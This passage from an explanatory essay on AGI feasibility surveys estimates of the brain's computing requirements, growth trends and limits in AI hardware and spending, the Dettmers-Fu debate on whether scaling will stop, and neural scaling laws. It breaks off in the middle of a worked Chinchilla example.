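All these methods ignore most of the brain's chemistry. An emulation may have to include some of it, and the compute needed would then rise very quickly. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the compute for each level of detail in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They multiplied the number of things to track by the FLOP per update and the updates per second. For example, a model of groups of neurons has 10¹³ connections, each needing one FLOP a hundred times a second, so it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

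| What the emulation tracks | Number of items | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10¹⁶ variables | 10²² |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ |
| Every single molecule | 10²⁵ | 10⁴³ |

These are rough figures. Carlsmith noticed that the roadmap's own inputs for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸.

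The estimates span 28 orders of magnitude almost entirely because it is unclear how much detail matters. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, most participants seemed to favour a level of detail between spiking neurons and small molecules, which implies between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. People who attend such a workshop are not a random sample, but a 2014 Future of Humanity Institute report nevertheless relied on the poll to centre its model near detailed electrical simulation. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question of how much detail matters as unresolved.

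### Whether single neurons are complicated

Even an estimate of the compute needed only to match the brain's performance can be very high if each neuron does something complicated. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers. When they removed the currents produced by one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons.

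He cautions that a more thorough search might find a smaller network that does as well, as Beniaguev's group expected. He also notes that predicting a system can take far more computation than the system could do for us. For example, it takes a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though we couldn't use the hurricane to run calculations of that size.

The extra complexity is supposed to lie in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. Carlsmith uses a simple example to show why modeling them might take little extra compute. Adding up a neuron's 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 FLOP, and computing whether it fires takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. Now suppose the neuron has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP function to the sum before the cell body combines the results. The branches then take 110 FLOP each and the cell body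 takes 20, for a total of 1,120, only 11 percent more. But this assumes that the program processes every input at every step. If it does arithmetic only when spikes arrive, the inputs take much less compute, and the branches could account for most of the total.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate the brain's compute at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, or one to ten billion FLOP/s per neuron. This estimate depends on neurons being computationally complicated. The figure per neuron is at least a million times Moravec's and nearly as high as that of Beniaguev's network. They say AGI might need less compute than the brain because engineers have more freedom than evolution had, or more because early versions of anything are crude. They guess an 80 percent chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, or about 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵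 FLOP/s. The bottom of that range overlaps with Carlsmith's.

Physics gives some reason to doubt that the brain itself performs as many as 10²¹ operations a second. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Performing 10²¹ operations a second would put the brain within a factor of ten of this limit even if each operation erased only one bit, and neurons use vastly more energy than the minimum on every spike. The limit doesn't cap the compute needed to emulate a brain, because a chemical reaction that uses almost no energy can take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate.

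### The case for a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for a much lower requirement in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks it 75 percent likely that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run, at human speed, a system that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. The estimate is for about three years after people have widely learned how to build such a system. The PC's graphics card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

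He starts from Carlsmith's count of synapses and spikes, takes the lower number of synapses and allows one FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He then argues that a sensible program wouldn't imitate neurons at all, and that this might reduce the compute needed by another factor of 100, though he admits he hasn't justified that number. He therefore calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound. He illustrates the argument with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Looser imitations had played the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

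The loose imitation works because its programmers understood what the console was for. Byrnes likewise assumes in his estimate that researchers will understand the principles behind the brain's learning well enough to program them directly. He thinks this assumption is where his estimate is most likely to be wrong, since researchers might miss an important principle and make up for it with brute-force computation.

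Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. In 2024 he raised that limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized thousands of books. The new limit is more than the graphics card's own memory holds, but Byrnes has not changed his odds.

### One chip and one data centre

A current AI chip performs at least 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak. The largest known data centres have the equivalent of roughly a million such chips, and 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ is 10²¹ FLOP/s. Dividing these figures by the estimates for one brain gives:

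| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Chips per brain | Brains per data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec; Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 10 million |
| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 100 | 10,000 to 100 million |
| Roadmap, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 to 10 |
| Roadmap, small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | 0.0001 |

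So unless the brain's chemistry matters in detail, someone already owns hardware that can do enough arithmetic per second for at least one human-level mind. Hardware runs below its peak speed in practice, but accounting for this changes only the low end of the Allyn-Feuer and Sanders row, from yes to doubtful.

Memory is a more serious problem than processing speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. At 100 gigabytes per chip, storing that much takes 1,000 chips, though a tenth of one chip is fast enough to process it. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that there is enough memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have enough to store the connections in his brain-sized simulation, so his program regenerated them at every step. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal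 brains more than processing speed does. If Byrnes is right that most synapses store almost no distinct information, an AGI could avoid the problem, but a brain emulation probably couldn't.

### Running a mind and producing one

These estimates cover only the compute needed to run a finished system. To estimate the compute needed to train one, we need the ratio of training compute to running compute, which is very different for the brain and current AI. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a twenty-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as a year of her work, since it takes twenty years. He contrasts this with the ratio of several hundred million that the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky had suggested for AI systems.

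At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for running a human-level mind, a year of thinking (about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Twenty years' worth takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the largest training runs of 2025 exceeded more than a hundredfold. Three hundred million years' worth takes about 10³¹ FLOP, or 100,000 times more than those runs used. Both totals rest on the same estimate for running the mind. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts draw on Carlsmith's work, has to choose between answers as far apart as these.

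Nobody has a settled explanation for the difference. Moravec pointed out that the human genome has only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. We may therefore inherit mainly an efficient way of learning, rather than a great deal of knowledge. The researcher Carl Shulman suggests that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and that people stop sooner because they die. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the difference.

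Training has one advantage over upbringing, because its results can be copied. Moravec imagined factory computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, which would learn once and have the results copied to any number of robots. A training run can therefore be worthwhile even if it takes far more compute than a human brain uses during childhood.

### A fast computer with nothing to run

A computer with brain-equivalent FLOP/s and plenty of memory won't produce a human-level mind without a suitable program. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around a billion dollars, reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020. That is above the top of Carlsmith's range, but nobody has produced a human-level mind with it.

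The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is an even clearer case. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all of them with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, at a million FLOP/s per neuron, takes about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, so Byrnes's graphics card could run more than 200,000 of these simulations at once. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models now reproduce specific behaviours. The map shows which neurons connect but leaves out most of what each connection does, and faster computers can't supply that information.

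The worm is a test of emulation, but someone who wants AGI can train a program instead of copying a brain. Training requires a method, suitable data and more compute than the finished program will use. In the discussion of his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that only the method is missing. He thinks that about a thousand graphics chips could already run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network, and that people would be training AGI on them today if they knew the rest of how the brain works. That would be a hardware overhang, in which sufficient hardware exists before anyone knows how to use it for AGI. His claim supports the possibility argument's premise about hardware, but not its premise about methods.

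### Is the brain a fair guide?

The human brain had to fit through a birth canal, run on 20 watts, grow from a single cell and use slow, unreliable parts. It could evolve only through modifications to what its ancestors already had. Engineers can use as much power and space as they can pay for, and they can start again from scratch. Some of the brain's machinery may exist only to cope with its constraints. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow nerve signals.

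Counting parts can also badly overstate how much a system computes. Carlsmith applies the method to a computer chip, Nvidia's V100, as if he didn't know how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that can switch about 10⁹ times a second, so at one FLOP per switch it would seem to perform 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴. The estimate is about 200,000 times too high because one useful operation takes a great many transistors, and the same could be true of synapses.

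Evolution also didn't select brains for most of the work people want AGI to do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that a program can play chess far better than any human with less computation than an insect brain uses. He thinks science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. Language models suggest that a good deal of office work may not need much computation. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it writes 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone talks, it runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A model ten times larger would run at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is still no more than Moravec's estimate for the brain.

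A human-level mind may also need more compute than simplified models of the brain suggest. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to exploit useful chemical processes, and a digital computer may need a lot of compute to imitate them. Neuroscientists also don't know what most of the brain's circuits do, so they can't test whether a simplified model leaves out something essential. I.J. Good's and Moravec's projections each depended on a single figure for the brain, which is more precision than the science supports.

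The differences between these estimates hardly matter for whether AGI can be built, because most of the estimates are already within reach. They matter more for when. Moravec's figure and the upper one from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders differ by seven orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that the processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that pace, it would take 26 to 45 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one for the same money.

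## How fast available compute grows, and what could stop it

Closing a gap of seven orders of magnitude would take 26 to 45 years at Sandberg and Bostrom's rates if spending on compute stayed constant. But spending has risen a lot. Leading models' training compute has grown fivefold a year, and at that rate the same gap would close in ten years. "The hardware trend" combines several trends, some of which can continue much longer than others.

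### What the trend consists of

The oldest of these trends is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He revised the period to two years in 1975. His law describes how many transistors fit on a chip, not how fast the chip runs or what it costs. For decades all three improved together, because smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power. From about 2005 the power savings shrank, and chips could no longer run much faster without overheating. Designers used the extra transistors to do more operations at once, which suited neural networks.

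Nvidia's P100 chip, from 2016, has 15 billion transistors. The processor in its GB300, from 2025, has 208 billion, partly because it joins two large pieces of silicon. That is 14 times as many, compared with the 23 times that doubling every two years would have given. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the P100's performance. Measured in orders of magnitude, the extra transistors account for about half of that gain. The other half comes mainly from circuits designed for neural networks, which multiply blocks of low-precision numbers together.

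The GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. But price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At 49 percent a year, price-performance rises tenfold in 5.8 years, within Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

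A developer's training compute is the money it spends multiplied by the compute each dollar buys:

growth in training compute ≈ growth in spending × growth in price-performance

By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of leading training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. Combined with a 1.49-fold annual gain in price-performance, that would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year. This is close to the observed fivefold growth, although the figures cover slightly different years. In orders of magnitude, spending contributes 0.54 a year and price-performance 0.17, so about three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending and a quarter from better chips.

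The fivefold yearly growth in compute for leading runs is the product of growth in the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and chips have become about 1.8 times faster each year (200-fold over nine years). The number of chips in a leading run has therefore roughly doubled each year (5 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 2), assuming that developers used the newest chips and kept them equally busy.

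The table gives Epoch AI's values as of November 2026, apart from the first row.

| Trend | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip, at Moore's two-year doubling | 1.41× | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Length of leading training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| Cost of leading training runs | 3.5× | 0.54 | 1.8 |
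| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 2.5 |

### Training runs grow faster than the supply of chips

The last row shows the supply, which grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and has grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google's chips show no such lull. Shipments from Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

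The supply of compute also grows mostly because spending grows. The largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute every year, supply grows about 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49).

The 2.5 figure is the yearly growth in new sales, not in the total number of chips in existence. That total is usually measured in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times as many as a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they reach 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, which brings the total to 53 million and then 137 million. The total therefore grows 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, gradually approaching the growth rate of sales.

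Suppose one developer has 10 percent of the world's AI compute and increases its compute fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share doubles every year, to 20, 40 and 80 percent. A year later it would need 160 percent, so its growth must slow before then unless the total starts growing faster. If it started with 1 percent, it would reach this limit only a little over three years later.

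No real developer is in exactly this position, because the two growth rates measure different things. The fivefold rate is for the total FLOP of individual training runs, while the 2.5-fold rate is for the combined speed of all new chips sold for any purpose. A run can grow because it lasts longer or because its developer moves chips from other work, even if the developer's share of the world's chips stays the same.

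Individual training runs still use a tiny part of the supply. The largest known one, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. An H100 that averages 30 percent of its peak performs about 10²² FLOP in a year. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation at the end of 2025, which together could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. Grok 4 used about a third of one percent of that. If the fraction doubled every year, one run would need the whole world's supply in a little over eight years. The developer would run short of chips well before then, since it also needs them for experiments and customers.

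The leading developers as a group are closer to the limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million |

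The five developers had a total of about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of 16 million. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half. These figures are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which also use AI chips to recommend videos and choose advertisements. Most of the remaining compute probably went to recommendation and advertising systems, smaller developers and other companies that rent chips.

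OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects this difference forward. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, and theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the total.

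They could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry did. Price-performance is rising 1.49-fold a year, so the industry's capital spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is close to a fifth of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, it expects growth to slow but not stop, because even constant spending would keep adding chips to those already running.

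### How long a run can last

Making runs longer is the cheapest way to increase training compute, because it needs no extra chips. But a long run commits the developer to the chips and methods it had at the start, and a competitor who starts later with better ones may finish first.

Epoch AI works out the longest sensible run from the rate of improvement. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, its estimates for longer periods. Together, a given budget then achieves 4.05 times as much each year. If a developer must finish by a certain date, it can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. The best length in years is

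1 ÷ ln(yearly improvement) = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 0.72

or 8.6 months. A developer with a year until its deadline could start at once and do 12 months' worth of training. If it waited 3.4 months, everything would be about 1.49 times better, and the remaining 8.6 months would be worth 12.8 months at today's standard. If it waited eight months, the last four would be worth only 10.2. The differences are small, so a run somewhat longer than the optimum loses little.

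Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, but they contribute a factor of only 1.4 to the fivefold annual growth, which is closer to a fifth on a logarithmic scale. Developers could make up for the lost growth by using more chips. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best run length further, because developers would gain more by waiting to start a run.

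### Power, memory and money

AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, comparable with New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. More efficient chips account for the difference, since leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Rahman's estimate in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. Most of the growth at these sites therefore requires new electricity.

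The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, but if the capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so construction of any larger site would probably have to be under way already to meet that date. Epoch AI's database may be missing such a site, since it covers only about 44 percent of global AI compute. Developers can also spread a run over several sites. For now, planned construction suggests that the growth of single sites will slow, and limited power may be one of the reasons.

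Shortages of memory and packaging could also limit the production of AI chips. An AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside them so that data has only a short distance to travel. Joining them requires a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor manufacturing. These companies can get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but they already use so much of the memory and packaging that getting more requires new factories.

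Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Memory has since become more of a concern. Its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The increase doesn't prove there is a shortage, because newer chips also carry more memory. Sales of computing power continued to grow throughout this period.

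The clearest limit in the figures is money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the large cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. In June 2026 five of them, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, were on course to spend more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Companies in that position have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. If the power of the largest site keeps growing 2.3-fold a year and the cost per gigawatt stays the same, the successor to a $38 billion site would cost about $200 billion two years later.

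Investors have so far been willing to fund more computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Customers also want more computing than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Strong demand makes it easier to pay for data centres, but it also means that companies give up potential revenue when they use chips for training instead of serving customers.

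Even willing investors may want to see results before they commit to the next increase. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a case in which they raise investment tenfold at a time. At fivefold growth a year, each step can take only 17 months, including the time to build the data centre, train the model and find out whether it was worth the money. If each step takes three years, growth can be no more than about 2.2-fold a year. If spending on training runs stopped rising, better price-performance alone would take about six years to raise training compute tenfold.

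### Dettmers's case that physics rules out AGI

The limits described so far would slow the growth of compute gradually. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on making models run efficiently, expects a much earlier stop. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that most people who discuss AGI treat computation as an abstraction and forget that it happens in physical machines.

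Dettmers begins with the difficulty of moving data. A chip has to bring numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes much more efficient, but moving data improves less because the data still has to travel across the chip or from outside it. Chips have several levels of fast memory built from the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because their contents are farther away. Dettmers says that designers could easily put ten billion billion FLOP/s on a single chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to use it.

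The H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but read only about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory, so it has to do about 300 operations with each byte to reach full speed. When a language model writes a token for one user, the chip reads each parameter, typically two bytes, and does two operations with it. That is one operation per byte, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Serving hundreds of users together reduces this idle time, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

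Dettmers next argues that chip makers have used up their easy gains. In his view, the performance a dollar buys peaked around 2018, and all later gains have come from features that can be added only once, such as special circuits for matrix arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory and shorter numbers. Chips went from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones, and he thinks going further would improve memory use or speed only by worsening the other. He expects improvements in how chips work together in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also thinks the transformer is close to the physical optimum.

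These claims matter because Dettmers thinks steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. He says better chips used to provide that growth at little extra cost, but developers now have to pay for it. In December 2025, he concluded that there was "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

His account of the past doesn't fit the figures. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, whereas they would have stayed fairly steady if better chips had provided most of the growth in compute. Price-performance has never improved nearly fast enough to prevent that rise. If anything, this strengthens his worry about cost, because growth has depended on ever larger budgets all along. Epoch AI agrees that the present pace cannot last without extraordinary economic change. They disagree about when it will end and whether growth will then stop or only slow.

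Price-performance has also risen since 2018. Epoch AI gives each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, scores about 0.64, and the GB300 scores 2.3, more than three times as much. Shorter number formats don't explain this gain, because Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its operations per second only by halving the length of the numbers scores no better.

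Dettmers could reply that Epoch AI uses the peak speeds that manufacturers list, so its measure would miss a chip that is too fast for its memory. A separate Epoch AI index is a better test of his argument because it accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So over that year, the movement of data did not hold chips back in the way his argument predicts.

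He also answers that the gains since 2018 came from features that designers can add only once. This may be true of each feature, so anyone who expects further gains has to assume that designers will find new features. But they have found several since the supposed peak, and he offers no proof that none remain.

### Unused capacity, and the first year of the forecast

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarizes his argument. Leading training runs often reach only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and chips serving users often reach less than 10 percent. Fu thinks better software and chip design can recover much of the rest. He also points out that finished models lag behind hardware because developers trained them on older chips. When he wrote,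 the effects of clusters with 100,000 or more of the latest chips had not yet appeared.

Raising utilization from 20 to 100 percent would multiply training compute by five, equal to one year's growth at the recent pace. Nobody reaches 100 percent, so the gain would be smaller, and developers could make it only once. Fu's other sources of improvement, such as training with 4-bit numbers, are also limited. His reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that progress is about to stop, but it doesn't show that fivefold annual growth can continue for long.

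Fu also sees low utilization as spare capacity, while Dettmers sees it as the expected result of chips that can calculate faster than they can fetch data. Fu has some evidence from his own work. He helped write FlashAttention, a 2022 program that performs a key step of the transformer with fewer reads and writes to memory. It made training the language model GPT-2 up to three times as fast on the same chips, so at least some of the time spent waiting for data was due to the software. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), the two still disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI agents had become very useful for practical work.

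A year after Dettmers's forecast, the hardware is still growing quickly. The largest data centre had computing power equivalent to about 470,000 H100s in December 2025, and Colossus 2 now has more than three times as much. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities is rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without step-by-step reasoning. The evidence on training runs is less conclusive, because developers have published little about the size of their largest runs since early 2025. The one-year version of Dettmers's forecast has failed, but he also allowed for a second year, which ends in December 2027.

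Even if scaling stops in 2027, AGI may still be possible. To rule it out, Dettmers would need to show that AGI requires more compute than people will have by then, and he gives no estimate of the requirement. Most estimates based on the brain are below what a single large data centre already provides. Dettmers argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't get enough energy from food to support both her own brain and a fetus with a larger one. But a gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. He also notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai have built models close to the best with far fewer resources, which suggests that progress doesn't depend entirely on more hardware.

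His conclusion depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to have little effect because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, factories are already automated, and many of the remaining tasks, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, aren't worth automating. If he is right, AGI in his sense may never arrive, but this argument doesn't apply to a system that only has to do essentially all cognitive work.

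## What more training compute buys, and the data it needs

More training compute brings AGI closer only if it produces better systems. In 1976 Moravec could only expect that it would. Since 2020 researchers have measured how much language models improve with more compute, and the measurements changed how the field works. Before then, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers hoped to make progress with new architectures (ways of arranging a network). Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 ImageNet network, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both said the measurements led them towards much larger systems.

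### Sutton's bitter lesson

Shortly before those results, Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) turned Moravec's expectation into a general claim about AI research. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for what it does. He says researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps at first and pleases the researchers, but progress then levels off. Eventually someone overtakes them using search or learning, general methods that use far more computation. He thinks these methods win because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, while the human knowledge in a program grows only as fast as people can add to it.

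His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, some teams used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to teams whose statistical methods used less of this knowledge and more computation.

Sutton picked these examples after the winners were known, and other general methods failed. The theorem provers Lighthill criticized were general and relied on search, but they failed because of the combinatorial explosion. General methods also have to be discovered. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. Someone had to think of that, and it works because an edge looks the same wherever it appears in an image.

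The economist Brad DeLong accepts the historical pattern, but in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) he asks which problems are enough like search and learning for the lesson to apply, and what people should do about the others once current methods run into diminishing returns. Much of the work in a definition of AGI lacks the fixed rules and clear winners that chess and Go have. Sutton also didn't say how much improvement a given amount of compute produces.

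### From an expectation to a curve

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and measured each one's loss.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. If it always gave the right token a probability of 10%, its loss would be 2.3. An untrained model that gives equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.4.

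Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell with training compute along a power law with an exponent of about 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut loss by about 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and halving it would take about a million times the compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but noted that it must flatten before loss reaches zero.

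These are poor returns, but the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to the fact that it held over so many orders of magnitude that developers could use cheap small models to predict the performance of expensive large ones. A developer can therefore estimate what a larger run will achieve before paying for it, whereas Moravec had to ask people to trust that a thousandfold faster machine would be worth having.

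### A tenfold increase, worked through

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
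- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size. The constant A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same roles.

The constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that DeepMind's original constants fitted it badly, because the team had rounded them and its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

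Take Chinchilla, a model from the DeepMind study with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train. With ten times as much, a developer can multiply both parameters and tokens by √10, or about 3.16, or spend the whole increase on one of them. The corrected formula gives:

| Use of the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from data | Total loss |
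|---|---|---|---|---|---|
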